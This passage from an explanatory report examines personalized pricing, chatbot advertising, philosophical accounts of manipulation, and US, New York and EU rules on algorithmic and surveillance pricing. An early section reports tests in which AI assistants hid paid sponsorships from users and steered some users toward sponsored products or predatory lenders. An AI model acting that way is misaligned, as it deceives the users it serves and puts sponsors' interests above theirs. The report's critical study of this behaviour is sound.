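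A chatbot can disclose that it is a machine, or that someone is paying it to promote a product. In a 2019 field experiment on loan renewals that Tannenbaum cites, telling people at the start that they were talking to a machine cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Javo introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant and still raised revenue. People may have become used to chatbots since then, though shopping for a sofa is also very different from renewing a loan.

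Disclosing sponsorship had much less effect in the e-book experiment. Warnings and labels reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label but didn't connect it with the chatbot's arguments. Some users may also dislike disclosure. *LLMAdBench* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 179 people who often failed to notice personalized ads inside a chatbot's answers and sometimes preferred the answers that didn't disclose the ads.

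Many assistants don't disclose a sponsor unless made to. In the flight tests, GPT-5.1 left out the sponsorship 89% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 98%. Wu and colleagues note that such omissions in a real product could break American rules on deceptive advertising. OpenAI has begun putting ads in ChatGPT, although an ad shown separately from the answer is less of a problem than one the model promotes.

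Shoppers can protect themselves better by changing what they ask for. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight test on twelve models, adding a short request for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open-weight models, and from 53% to zero across two from OpenAI. With every fare side by side, the model can't easily leave out the cheaper flight or describe it in a way that puts people off. But shoppers have to know to ask for the table, and most people in the e-book experiment didn't suspect they needed one.

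## When does an incentive become manipulation?

The chatbots changed what readers thought of their options by praising sponsored books and describing the others flatly. A surge fare changes the options themselves by making one more expensive. Most people would call the first manipulation and the second an incentive, but many personal prices and discounts are harder to classify. Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line, and four cases show how much the disagreement matters.

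- A rider sees before booking that rain has pushed the fare from $15 to $30.
- A shop emails a $10 coupon to a customer who keeps hesitating over a $60 pair of shoes. Her neighbor pays $60 and never hears about the coupon.
- An online pharmacy charges most people $10 for a delivered medicine, but charges one customer $18 because its data suggest that she can't leave home.
- A shop shows a crossed-out price of $90 beside the $60 shoes, although it has never charged $90.

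### Four accounts of manipulation

Manipulation is commonly thought to bypass or corrupt a person's reasoning. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". On this view, a price that the buyer understands can't be manipulative just because it is high. But it is hard to say what counts as corrupting someone's reasoning. If an influence has to bypass reasoning completely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, hardly anything is manipulation, but if any influence other than a good reason counts, even wearing a suit to a job interview is manipulation.

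Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of such standards. On this view, a home energy letter designed to make a family feel far guiltier than its gas use warranted would be manipulative, even if every figure in it was correct.

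Nagging is a problem for Noggle's account because it can wear people down without misleading them. In 2025 he answered that such pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgment, and that acting this way is also a mistake. If he is right, Uber's message to a driver who is $10 short of $330 manipulates her when it keeps her on the road even though she thinks she ought to go home.

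The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudges with the economist Richard Thaler, defines manipulation more broadly. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), he calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. By this definition, even a true statement can be manipulative. One of his examples is banks that played on people's dislike of losing things by urging customers not to "lose" their overdraft protection, an expensive service. He deliberately leaves open how much engagement is sufficient, but suggests that manipulated people often feel justifiably betrayed when they find out what happened. Barnhill (2016) questions whether the definition covers every case, since someone can also manipulate responses that don't call for deliberation, such as an attraction to a particular food.

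*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by exploiting weak points in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. This definition fits an app that identifies users who buy on impulse after midnight and sends them offers then. It fits guilt trips and peer pressure less well, because the person being influenced usually knows what is happening.

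### Where the accounts agree

The table applies these definitions to the four cases. The philosophers themselves might not accept every answer.

| Case | Corrupts reasoning (Raz) | Induces a faulty belief, desire or emotion (Noggle) | Engages reflection too little (Sunstein) | Covertly exploits a weak point (Susser and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge fare shown before booking | No | No | No | No |
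| Undisclosed personal discount | No | Only if the shop misleads people about it | Arguable | Only if it targets a weakness such as impulse buying |
| Higher price for someone stuck at home | No | Only if the pharmacy misleads her about it | Arguable | Arguable |
| Fake crossed-out price | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The surge fare isn't manipulation on any of these accounts. The rider knows the price and can compare it with the bus or with waiting. That would change if the app falsely warned that the fare was about to rise again.

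The fake crossed-out price is manipulation on all four. Suppose the shoes are worth $55 to a shopper, but the crossed-out $90 convinces her that they are good quality and worth $65. She buys them for $60 and loses $5. Another shopper, to whom the shoes are worth $70, would have bought them anyway and loses nothing, though the shop tried to trick her too. The same trick can work without an outright lie. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Sunstein gives the example of an airline ticket advertised at "just $199" that costs $299 after fees, which he classes as deception.

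The undisclosed discount is harder to judge because it affects two people. The customer with the coupon gets a real $10 off. If the email says the offer is for the shop's most loyal customers but it went to people who hesitate, the shop has misled her. Otherwise she has no complaint. Her neighbor knows the price she is paying but not that waiting might have lowered it. Sunstein's test is whether the neighbor had a fair chance to decide. Shops don't normally tell customers about every promotion, and Sunstein accepts that what people expect from sellers affects what counts as manipulation. On Susser and colleagues' account, the discount is hidden, but buying promptly isn't a weakness in how the neighbor makes decisions.

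The accounts are least clear about the woman who can't leave home. The pharmacy has told her the true price, and she can think about it for as long as she likes. It hides its reason for charging her more, and it has found a weakness, but one in her circumstances rather than in how she decides. Some philosophers also count certain kinds of pressure as manipulation. Joel Rudinow argued in 1978 that pressure is manipulative when it plays on a supposed weakness that leaves the target unable to resist. On that view, the pharmacy may be manipulating her if having no other pharmacy counts as a weakness.

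Another philosopher, Alan Strudler, proposed that changing someone's behavior is manipulative if the method works only because the person is unaware of it. A shopper who knew that the shop had invented the $90 price would have no reason to think $60 was a bargain. The neighbor who knew about the coupon could hold out for it, as some participants did in Porat's experiment. But the woman at home would still have to pay $18 if she knew everything, unless she could get a friend to order for her. Secrecy is therefore essential to the fake price, somewhat important to the discount and hardly important to the pharmacy's price.

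### Exploitation and unfairness

The pharmacy's price is better described as exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of someone's need or lack of alternatives. A person can fully understand an exploitative deal and still gain from it. If the medicine is worth $100 to the woman, she is $82 better off buying it at $18 than going without. At $10 she would have been $90 better off, so the pharmacy has used her lack of alternatives to take an extra $8 from her.

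Whether this is exploitation depends on facts about the price that she may not know. If she lives on a remote farm and delivery costs the pharmacy $8 more, the pharmacy is only recovering its costs. If another pharmacy would deliver for $10, she could refuse to pay $18.

Manipulation can harm a buyer more than exploitation does. A manipulated buyer, like anyone who overestimates what a product is worth, can end up worse off than if she had bought nothing.

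A price can be unfair without being manipulative or exploitative. Someone who saw the highest price for eggs in the Instacart tests could reasonably object to paying more than the next shopper for no good reason. But the shopper knew the price, and if Instacart assigned prices at random, as it said, the tests didn't single out people who had no alternative. Equal treatment doesn't rule out manipulation either, since a shop can manipulate all its customers by showing them the same fake $90 price.

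Separating these complaints also makes it less important to settle the definition of manipulation. Barnhill has argued that in practical ethics it often matters more to identify what people object to in an influence, then ask whether that feature is a problem. The philosopher Sophie Gibert goes further, arguing that manipulation is never wrong in itself, only when it violates some other right. The fake price, for example, might violate a right not to be deceived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Gibert would have to find such a right in every clear case of wrongful manipulation, which may be difficult.

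### Offers that people accept freely

The usual defense of incentives is that people can refuse them. A Times Higher Education review of *Strings Attached*, by the political scientist Ruth Grant, explains that an incentive is a voluntary trade that benefits both sides, so it is hard to see any moral harm in it. Grant (2012) replies that incentives are also a form of power because, like coercion and persuasion, they are a way for some people to get others to do what they want. In her view, someone who uses incentives may need a better justification than the fact that people accepted them.

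One of her examples, mentioned in a Cato Institute review, is a state legislator's suggestion of paying poor women $1,000 to have their tubes tied. The offer is made openly and any woman could turn it down, so most accounts of manipulation give little reason to object to it. Yet one could reasonably ask why the state would want poor women in particular to have fewer children, and how freely a woman who badly needed $1,000 could refuse.

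Defenders of incentives reasonably reply that taking away an offer doesn't help someone who has few other options. If the pharmacy stopped delivering to the woman at home, she would lose a service worth $82 to her. And if every incentive needed a moral defense, even a sale on umbrellas would need one.

The umbrella sale is easy to defend, however, because it gives people a cheaper option that they can easily ignore. The pharmacy's price is harder to defend. If she would pay $10 under a rule against personal prices, then $10 is a better comparison than no delivery, which makes the pharmacy's price look generous. Thinking of incentives as power draws attention to who sets the price, what they want from it and what people lose by refusing.

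Most drivers who pay New York's congestion toll lose money, so the toll needs a justification, and the city can cite less traffic and better transit. A company that raises one customer's price because she is stuck at home can cite only its own profit, unless that profit pays for something she would otherwise lose.

### Nudges that learn

A surge fare changes the price, so it isn't a nudge, but showing a crossed-out price beside it could be. The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" for nudges that software keeps adjusting based on data about the person it is steering.

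*'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2016) compares a speed hump with Google Maps. A speed hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances. Google Maps suggests a route, and if the driver ignores it, the app works out a new one from the car's position and current traffic. Systems like Google Maps adapt to each person's behavior, send data back to their designers, and use population-wide trends to refine what each person sees.

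Prices and nudges can work together. Suppose a shopping app shows a customer 10% off with a countdown clock, and she ignores it. The next day it shows her the same discount with a crossed-out price, and she buys. From then on, the app shows her crossed-out prices, and it may also try them on people who behave like her. The discount is an incentive and would be the same for everyone, but how the app presents it depends on what has worked on her before.

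Constantly adjusting a nudge doesn't by itself make it manipulative. A driver who follows Google Maps around a traffic jam usually arrives sooner, which is what she wanted. But if a nudge works by exploiting a weakness, adjustment can make it more effective, because the system can find a different weakness in each person, and can do so for millions of people at once. Yeung worries that companies use these methods for their own purposes, and that the people they steer can't see how the software works.

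### Telling the customer

Suppose the pharmacy told the woman that she was paying $8 more because its data suggested she couldn't go anywhere else. The influence would no longer be covert, so Susser and colleagues would no longer count it as manipulation. But she would still have to pay $18, and the pharmacy would still be exploiting her.

The best argument for disclosure is that it respects people's right to make their own decisions. As Yeung explains, if a company adequately discloses its methods and people agree to them, there is little to object to under traditional liberal theory. Disclosure can also help customers who can't walk away, because other people can act on it. Fear of ill will led ZipRecruiter to cap its personalized prices, and Instacart ended its price tests amid public anger. A pharmacy that had to state its reason for charging $18 might decide to charge $10.

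Yeung doubts that notices and consent work this well in practice. She cites an estimate that a person would need 244 hours a year to read every privacy policy they encounter online. A policy might also say only that a company uses personal data to set prices, which wouldn't tell the woman why she was paying more. Yeung also argues that agreeing to share data is different from agreeing to be deceived. A shopper who accepts a shop's privacy policy hasn't given the shop permission to invent a $90 price.

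More specific notices might remove the objection that a nudge is hidden, but they may also weaken the nudge. Yeung imagines a cafeteria sign explaining that healthy food is displayed more prominently so that customers will choose it. Customers who read the sign may be less likely to pick the salad. The "Sponsored" labels in the e-book experiment, by contrast, made little difference.

Sunstein argues that manipulation should usually be open, but that openness isn't enough to justify it. If a cinema announced that its previews contained subliminal advertising, people could still object. He gives more weight to real consent. An alcoholic who asks his wife to use any technique to stop him drinking has no complaint if she manipulates him. Similarly, a driver could ask Uber to keep urging her to work until she had earned her rent. Her consent would be very different if Uber sent the messages by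 default and left her to find the setting that turns them off.

Disclosure can therefore end manipulation if, before the person decides, it corrects the mistake that the influence depends on. A note beside the shoes saying "we have never charged $90" would do that, but no shop would want to write it. A lower price or a second pharmacy would help the woman at home more than an explanation would.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

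A company can also mislead its customers without anyone deciding to. Suppose a grocer's software tests different crossed-out prices beside a $4.99 bottle of ketchup, showing each one to 10,000 shoppers.

| Crossed-out price | Shoppers who buy |
|---|---|
| $5.29 | 400 |
| $5.59 | 440 |
| $5.99 | 500 |

The software picks $5.99 because it sells the most ketchup. The grocer has never charged that price, but nobody there chose it or looked at the results.

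Sunstein says that manipulation requires intent. Cold weather can change what people do without making them think about it, but it would be odd to say that the weather manipulates them. A good argument for this view is that an accusation of manipulation is a criticism of how someone treated another person. A grocer who shows a false price because of a database error has made a mistake but hasn't tried to steer anyone. If the result is bad, the law can deal with it without calling it manipulation.

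The best reply is that the grocer did intend to sell more ketchup and let the software use whatever worked. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that someone can manipulate by intending to get their way and being reckless about how they do it. Michael Klenk, also a philosopher, argues that manipulators don't care whether their method shows people a good reason to do what the manipulator wants. A system that evaluates crossed-out prices only by sales fits both descriptions.

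Klenk's account may count too much as manipulation, however. A grocer who tests larger photographs and keeps whichever sells the most may care just as little why they work, even if they work because shoppers can read the label. It would be strange to call the larger photograph manipulation. A narrower version would blame companies only if they failed to take reasonable care. Any grocer should know that an invented crossed-out price could mislead people, so letting software choose one without checking is careless. If the grocer sees the results and leaves the false price up, it is hard to claim that nobody intended to mislead.

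Some versions of the trickery account also consider what the seller believes. In Noggle's 1996 version, manipulators try to induce beliefs or feelings that they regard as faulty. If Uber believes that its disputed discounts are real, it isn't manipulating riders on this version, even if many of them misunderstand the offers. Other philosophers judge by whether the resulting belief is actually faulty, so a sincere seller could still be manipulating people.

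The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other ways to treat systems that nobody designed to manipulate. One is to drop the requirement of intent, and another is to say that such systems manipulate only in a looser sense. Either way, the shopper who buys the ketchup because of a false price has the same false belief and spends the same money. Intent matters when deciding whom to blame, but a rule that protected shoppers only from deliberate tricks would miss many of the tricks that software finds by trial and error.

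Exploitation can arise in the same way, since pricing software can charge stranded customers more without anyone seeking them out. Nobody at the pharmacy needs to know the woman at home exists, but the pharmacy chose to maximize profit and keeps the extra $8.

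## Which personalized prices have American lawmakers restricted?

In New York State, a pharmacy that uses a housebound customer's personal data to charge her $18 must tell her that an algorithm used her data. A New York City bill would ban that price even with the notice. Since 2025, American lawmakers have been choosing between requiring disclosure and banning such prices. Both approaches still allow surge fares and other prices that follow supply and demand.

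### An eleven-word notice

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on November 10, 2025. If a company's algorithm uses a customer's personal data to set a price, the company must show this notice with the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." According to the law firm Kelley Drye's *New York’s Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Law Takes Effect*, the act applies in shops as well as online. Personal data includes anything that could reasonably be linked to a particular person or device. Another law firm, Proskauer, says the notice has appeared in food delivery apps.

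The law firm Duane Morris (2026) explains that prices an algorithm bases on general demand, supply or stock levels don't need the notice. The act also exempts some transport and delivery services that use location to price trips, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025). Ride-hailing apps need the rider's location to quote a fare, so without this exemption almost every ride might carry the notice. A fare that also depended on how often the rider had accepted the first quote would presumably still need the notice.

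The state's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation without proving anyone was harmed. But she must first send a cease-and-desist letter that gives the company time to comply, so a company can probably avoid the penalty by adding the notice after the letter arrives.

The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued to block the act, arguing that the notice violated the First Amendment by forcing shops to express a misleading opinion written by the government. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge, dismissed the case. He found the notice factual, uncontroversial, and reasonably related to the state's interest in informing shoppers about prices.

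The notice is accurate but not very useful. It reads the same whether the customer's data lowered her price by $2 or raised it by $8. The woman at home would learn that the pharmacy had used her data, but not which data it used or that most people pay $10.

### The FTC's draft

The disclosures in the FTC's proposed policy statement of August 19, 2026, are more detailed. If shoppers reasonably expect a price not to depend on their personal data, a company that personalizes it should disclose that the price is personalized, the basis for personalizing it, and the types of data used. Failing to do so would probably violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices.

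The draft suggests that a retailer would probably disclose enough by telling a customer that the price reflects her estimated willingness to pay, based on her past purchases from the same retailer through the same account. Saying only that the price was "specially selected" for her would not be enough. The more detailed notice would let her correct a mistake in the data or shop elsewhere. The FTC compares this notice to the one required by the federal law on credit reports, under which a company must tell people when a report has led it to charge them more.

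The draft gives several examples of undisclosed prices that would raise concerns:

- A hotel charges more because its data suggest that a guest is traveling to a funeral.
- A grocery chain charges a delivery customer more for milk because several children live in the household.
- A retailer charges more for a home-security camera because court filings show that the customer was recently the victim of a crime.
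- A ride-hailing company charges more for a trip to a medical facility because the rider seems to have a life-threatening emergency.
- A food delivery company charges more because the customer seems unable to leave home.

In each case, the seller takes advantage of a customer's need or lack of alternatives. Yet in the draft, the FTC treats these prices as likely violations because the seller hasn't disclosed them. The draft doesn't settle whether the hotel could lawfully charge the mourner more if it told her exactly why. In a footnote, the FTC declines for now to say whether some personalized prices are unfair even when fully disclosed.

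Some personalized prices are arguably unfair under the law. A practice is legally unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Disclosure helps people avoid a high price only if they can buy elsewhere, and the woman at home can't. But the FTC would have to show that the extra $8 is a substantial injury, and the pharmacy could answer that its pricing also gives other customers lower prices.

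FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in the agency's announcement that the FTC has no legal authority to ban personalized pricing in all circumstances. The statement wouldn't create new law either. The agency would still have to prove in each case that a company had broken an existing law or rule.

The comment period on the FTC's draft policy closed in September, and the agency had not issued a final version as of November 14, according to anoni.net's *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill and the FTC's draft policy* (2026). The FTC has also ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices, according to Smalley's *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (2026). Members of Congress have introduced bills on personalized pricing, but none has passed.

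### States and cities that chose a ban

| Place | What the ban covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Food retailers and delivery services that use personal data to charge a customer more for food | In force since October 1, 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers and third-party delivery services; other businesses must disclose personalized prices | Takes effect July 1, 2027 |
| New Jersey | Groceries and other food | Signed July 23, 2026; takes effect August 1, 2027 |
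| New York State | Sales online and in stores, with some exceptions | Passed in June 2026; unsigned as of November 13 |
| Seattle | Surveillance pricing | Signed in October 2026 |
| New York City | Goods and services, online and in stores, with some exceptions | Passed November 12, 2026; awaiting the mayor's signature in early December |

*FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Skadden, explains that the state laws differ in substance as well as date. Maryland bans only the use of personal data to set higher food prices, which may leave a large gap. A grocer could raise the shelf price to $12 for everybody, then send a $2 coupon to the customers most likely to stop buying. The others would pay $2 more than the coupon holders, but the grocer could say it had used personal data only to lower prices.

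To close that gap, a regulator would have to decide what the ordinary price really was. In comments on the FTC's draft, the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, recommended comparing a personal price with the retailer's real internal baseline. If the grocer's records showed a target price of $10, the $12 label would look like a markup for everyone without a coupon.

*New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (ABC7 New York, 2026) calls the law signed by Governor Mikie Sherrill one of the country's strongest bans on personalized prices. New Jersey's law is the first state law that lets customers sue over personalized prices themselves. Connecticut's law covers many more products because it applies to all retailers.

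Vimal (2026) reports that New York State's One Fair Price Act would amend the section of law that contains the disclosure act. Legislators left digital price tags legal, according to Campbell's *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (2026). In *New York legislature passes key bill to curb personalized pricing* (2026), Consumer Reports urged Governor Kathy Hochul to strengthen the bill and sign it. She hadn't signed it by November 13, and Smalley reports that its supporters feared she would weaken it if she did.

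The city council passed its own bill by 44 votes to 5. Mayor Zohran Mamdani praised it, but *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026), on the council legislation tracker intro.nyc, still listed it as awaiting his signature in early December. A city bill becomes law without the mayor's signature unless he vetoes it within 30 days. This one would take effect a year after becoming law.

California also had a bill, which Schwartz (2026) supported on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, in *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing*. But Smalley's November list of states with bans included only Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey, not California or Colorado. In August, Lent and colleagues counted more than 50 bills on the subject pending in 26 states.

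### What New York City would still allow

The city bill prohibits a business from using an algorithm and personal data to offer different customers different prices for the same thing. A surge fare would still be legal, according to anoni.net's account of the bill. Location data that customers provide doesn't count as personal data if the company uses it to calculate a trip or delivery fee, or to measure local supply and demand. In May, council leaders proposed a separate bill to restrict dynamic pricing, according to the NYC Food Policy Center's *New York Takes On Surveillance and Dynamic Pricing*.

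The bill also allows some discounts that depend on who the customer is. A loyalty program that customers choose to join can sort its members into tiers by past purchases, as long as the business doesn't combine that history with other personal data. Businesses can also offer discounts to veterans, seniors or teachers, but customers have to declare that status themselves, so a shop couldn't give someone a senior discount because her browsing suggests she is 70. The business must clearly disclose both kinds of discount.

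A senior discount based on stated age has an advantage over one based on age estimated by software. Everyone can see the rule, so a 70-year-old who didn't get the discount knows to ask for it.

The bill would fine businesses up to $1,000 per violation. If the pharmacy makes an extra $8 on each order from the woman at home, $1,000 fines would wipe out the gain as long as the city caught more than one order in 125. But personalized prices are hard to detect from outside, as the volunteers who checked Uber and Lyft fares found. The bill would help by requiring businesses that use surveillance pricing or custom discounts to tell shoppers, on request, which personal data they considered and how. A business with fewer than 15 locations nationwide that operates mainly in physical shops in the city could avoid a fine for a first violation by correcting it and refunding customers within 30 days.

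The city's consumer agency, DCWP, would enforce the ban. It told the council that customers should also be able to sue, and that businesses should use data collected for a discount program only for that program.

### One coupon, three sets of rules

Suppose a grocer in New York City sells a bag of coffee for $12. Its software detects that a loyalty program member has bought less coffee lately and sends her a $2 coupon.

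The coupon probably needs the notice under the state's disclosure act, which covers offers and announcements as well as price labels (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A*). The attorney general has said personalized prices are most common in apps and loyalty programs, where companies use customer data to tailor discounts or prices. The woman would therefore see a notice on a price $2 lower than usual. Her neighbor, who pays $12, might see no notice, even if the software had predicted from his purchases that he would buy the coffee anyway.

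Under the FTC's draft, whether undisclosed personalized pricing is deceptive depends on what shoppers expect. The draft says they expect everyone in a store to see the same shelf price, but many people know that coupons vary. The Future of Privacy Forum asked the agency whether all undisclosed personalized pricing would count as deceptive, or only pricing that leads to higher prices. Until the FTC answers, a cautious grocer would tell a customer that it set her discount by using her loyalty-account purchases to estimate what she would pay. The FTC would have a stronger case for deception if the grocer called the coupon a reward for loyalty but sent it to customers who seemed about to stop shopping there.

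Under the city bill, the coupon's legality depends on how the grocer chose who would get it. The answers in the table are only likely, because no court has ruled on these cases.

| Who gets $2 off | State disclosure act | FTC draft | City bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone this week | No notice | No disclosure | Allowed |
| Program members who have bought ten bags | Notice arguably needed | Little risk if the terms are clear | Allowed if clearly disclosed |
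| Program members whose purchases suggest they may stop buying | Notice probably needed | Safer to disclose | Unclear |
| People whose browsing suggests they are comparing prices | Notice probably needed | Safer to disclose | Banned |

The case in the third row will probably matter most to businesses, because it resembles what uplift models do. The grocer uses only purchase history, which the city bill allows, but it is unclear whether a group chosen by prediction counts as a loyalty tier. If so, much of today's coupon targeting could continue inside loyalty programs. Otherwise, shops would have to use rules customers can see, such as a discount after ten bags.

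The Partnership for New York City, a business group, told the council that the bill would prohibit restaurants from sending "we miss you" offers to lapsed diners and online shops from offering discounts on abandoned baskets. Under the version that passed, a restaurant might be able to make its offer through an opt-in program. An online shop would probably have to drop its discount or offer it to everyone, because an abandoned basket isn't a past purchase.

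### Would a ban raise or lower prices?

Opponents say the bans would take discounts away from people who need them. The technology trade group NetChoice (2026) argued that the city bill's definition was broad enough to cover everyday discounts that make groceries more affordable. Gilman (2026), a former FTC official, makes a similar case against the FTC's draft in *Fine Print for Every Price*. He points out that personalized pricing often lowers prices for price-sensitive buyers, who tend to have lower incomes. He cites the simulation of Prague taxi fares by Buchholz and colleagues, in which personal fares left most riders better off than a uniform fare and increased the number of rides by up to 7.6%.

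That simulation also found a small loss for riders as a group, as Gilman acknowledges. It doesn't show that the riders who gained were poor. The buyers in Dubé and Misra's ZipRecruiter study, which he also cites, were companies, so the study doesn't show how poor households would fare.

A ban can take away a discount or remove a markup, depending on the price the shop would charge everyone instead. In the earlier example, a shop charged customer A $12 and customer B $10. It expected to earn $3.60 from A and $2.40 from B at $12, or $3.00 from either at $10. If the shop must charge everyone one of those prices, the more profitable choice depends on how many customers resemble A and how many resemble B.

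| Customers | Expected profit at $12 | Expected profit at $10 | Effect of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two like A, one like B | $9.60 | $9.00 | B's price rises by $2 |
| One like A, two like B | $8.40 | $9.00 | A's price falls by $2 |

In the first case, the industry groups are right, because people like B lose their discount and nobody pays less. In the second, the ban lowers A's price without raising anyone else's. So the same law could help buyers of one product and hurt buyers of another, even in the same shop.

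Supporters of bans often cite the Instacart tests, and the NYC Food Policy Center repeats the $1,200 estimate. But if Instacart assigned shoppers to prices at random, as it said, the city's ban might not have stopped the tests. (Instacart presumably had to recognize each shopper's account or device to keep her in the same test group, and the bill defines personal data broadly enough that a court might count this.)

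*NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) reports that the council also cited an investigation of Target, which found that the price of a television in the store's app changed by $100 depending on the shopper's location. This example is closer to what the bill would prohibit, because the app used the shopper's own location to price something other than a trip or delivery. It shows that a retailer has varied a price this way, but not how much such pricing costs shoppers overall.

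Some supporters make arguments that don't depend on whether most buyers pay more or less. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, told the council that exploiting people's personal information to set prices is unfair in itself. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another advocacy group, told Smalley that customers used to benefit from being essentially anonymous when a shop set its prices. Still, a shopper who would gladly trade her purchase history for $2 off coffee could reasonably object to a law that stopped her.

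### Is disclosure enough?

The Center for American Progress' *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* argues that the agency should also limit harmful uses of personal data and give people more control over how companies use their data to set prices. These measures would help the woman at home more than a notice she can't act on, though disclosure may be enough for shoppers with alternatives.

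Gilman thinks even the FTC's disclosure rule goes too far. He asks how many consumers must expect a uniform price before a company has to disclose that its prices are personalized. He also disputes the agency's claim that disclosing personalized prices would not reduce their benefits to consumers, arguing that disclosure changes how people behave. Porat's gift-card experiment, in which many people who knew about the pricing refused good offers, supports him on this point.

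Gilman is less convincing when he says that no study the FTC cites supports its claim that consumers are less likely to benefit as personalized pricing becomes more sophisticated. In the ZipRecruiter study, buyers' surplus tended to fall as the company used more kinds of data. But there were exceptions, so he is right that the pattern isn't a general rule.

In one of the papers the FTC cites, Jin, Wagman and Zhong recommend that regulators focus on market structure and competition instead of treating all personalized pricing alike. By that standard, the pharmacy's price would deserve more scrutiny than a coffee coupon in a neighborhood with five grocers. But regulators would have to investigate each market, which is slower and more expensive than enforcing a general ban.

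The studies both sides cite measure prices, not the effects of these laws, which are probably too new to have produced much evidence. Maryland's ban had been in force for only about two months by early December 2026. Researchers have a better chance of learning from New York's disclosure act, because an app can show the notice to a customer in Manhattan but not to one in Jersey City. They could compare how often similar customers in the two places buy and what they pay, at least until New Jersey's ban takes effect in August 2027. They could also compare grocery prices in Maryland and Virginia before and after October 2026, but they would need to record what shoppers paid after coupons, since shelf prices alone wouldn't show whether the ban had taken discounts away.

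## How do European, British and Chinese rules separate influence from manipulation?

American lawmakers have mostly asked whether sellers use personal data to set prices. European law focuses more often on whether a seller distorted a customer's decision, which is closer to what philosophers mean by manipulation. In the European Union (EU), the AI Act bans a few seriously harmful uses of artificial intelligence, while consumer law covers everyday selling, with or without software.

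### The AI Act's two bans

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that harmfully manipulate or deceive people. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking either ban.

The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divides the first ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

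- Someone markets an AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques are meant to materially distort people's behavior, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision the person wouldn't otherwise have made.
- The distorted behavior causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

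The second ban also requires material distortion and significant harm. When the guidelines came out in February 2025, a Commission official said they weren't legally binding, according to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*. They still show how the Commission reads the law.

Under the guidelines, both bans leave room for "lawful persuasion", which Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes as persuasion that is transparent and respects individual autonomy. A chatbot that says it works for a furniture shop and gives a customer true reasons to buy a sofa should count as lawful. But openness isn't always enough, because the guidelines also cover techniques that people notice but can't resist. Sunstein similarly thought that announcing subliminal advertising wouldn't excuse it.

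The guidelines do not require anyone to intend the manipulation, and they reject Privacy World's suggestion that the provider or user of the system must intend to cause significant harm. They cover systems that pick up manipulative techniques from their training data, or because those techniques improve their performance. The grocer's software that settled on a false "original" price for ketchup could therefore meet the second condition. The European Commission makes an exception if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions.

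The harm condition keeps most commercial steering outside the ban. In the earlier example, a shopper misled by a crossed-out $90 lost $5 on a pair of shoes. Under the guidelines, the number of people affected matters, but the effect on each individual must also be significant. An AI tool whose invented discounts cost a million shoppers $5 each probably wouldn't meet the condition, despite the $5 million total. The guidelines give more serious examples, such as a chatbot that sells fraudulent products. The law firm Wiggin gives the example of an algorithm that targets people in low-income postcodes with predatory financial products. A chatbot that steers someone to a predatory lender, as several did in Wu and colleagues' tests, comes much closer to the ban than one that pushes a sponsored e-book.

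The ban on exploiting vulnerability probably doesn't protect a housebound customer whose pharmacy charges her $18 for a medicine that costs others $10. She would buy the medicine at either price, so the higher one doesn't distort her behavior, and the extra $8 is unlikely to count as significant harm. Pricing software charges the most to people whose purchases barely respond to price, so a legal test that requires changed behavior will tend to exclude them.

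National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans, and anyone can complain to them. They don't appear to have announced a fine under either ban. The online guide *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices* describes a ban on AI-generated child abuse material that wasn't in the original text of Article 5, so lawmakers seem to have extended the article since 2024. The guide still lists both material distortion and significant harm as conditions for the ban on manipulation.

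### The consumer-law layer

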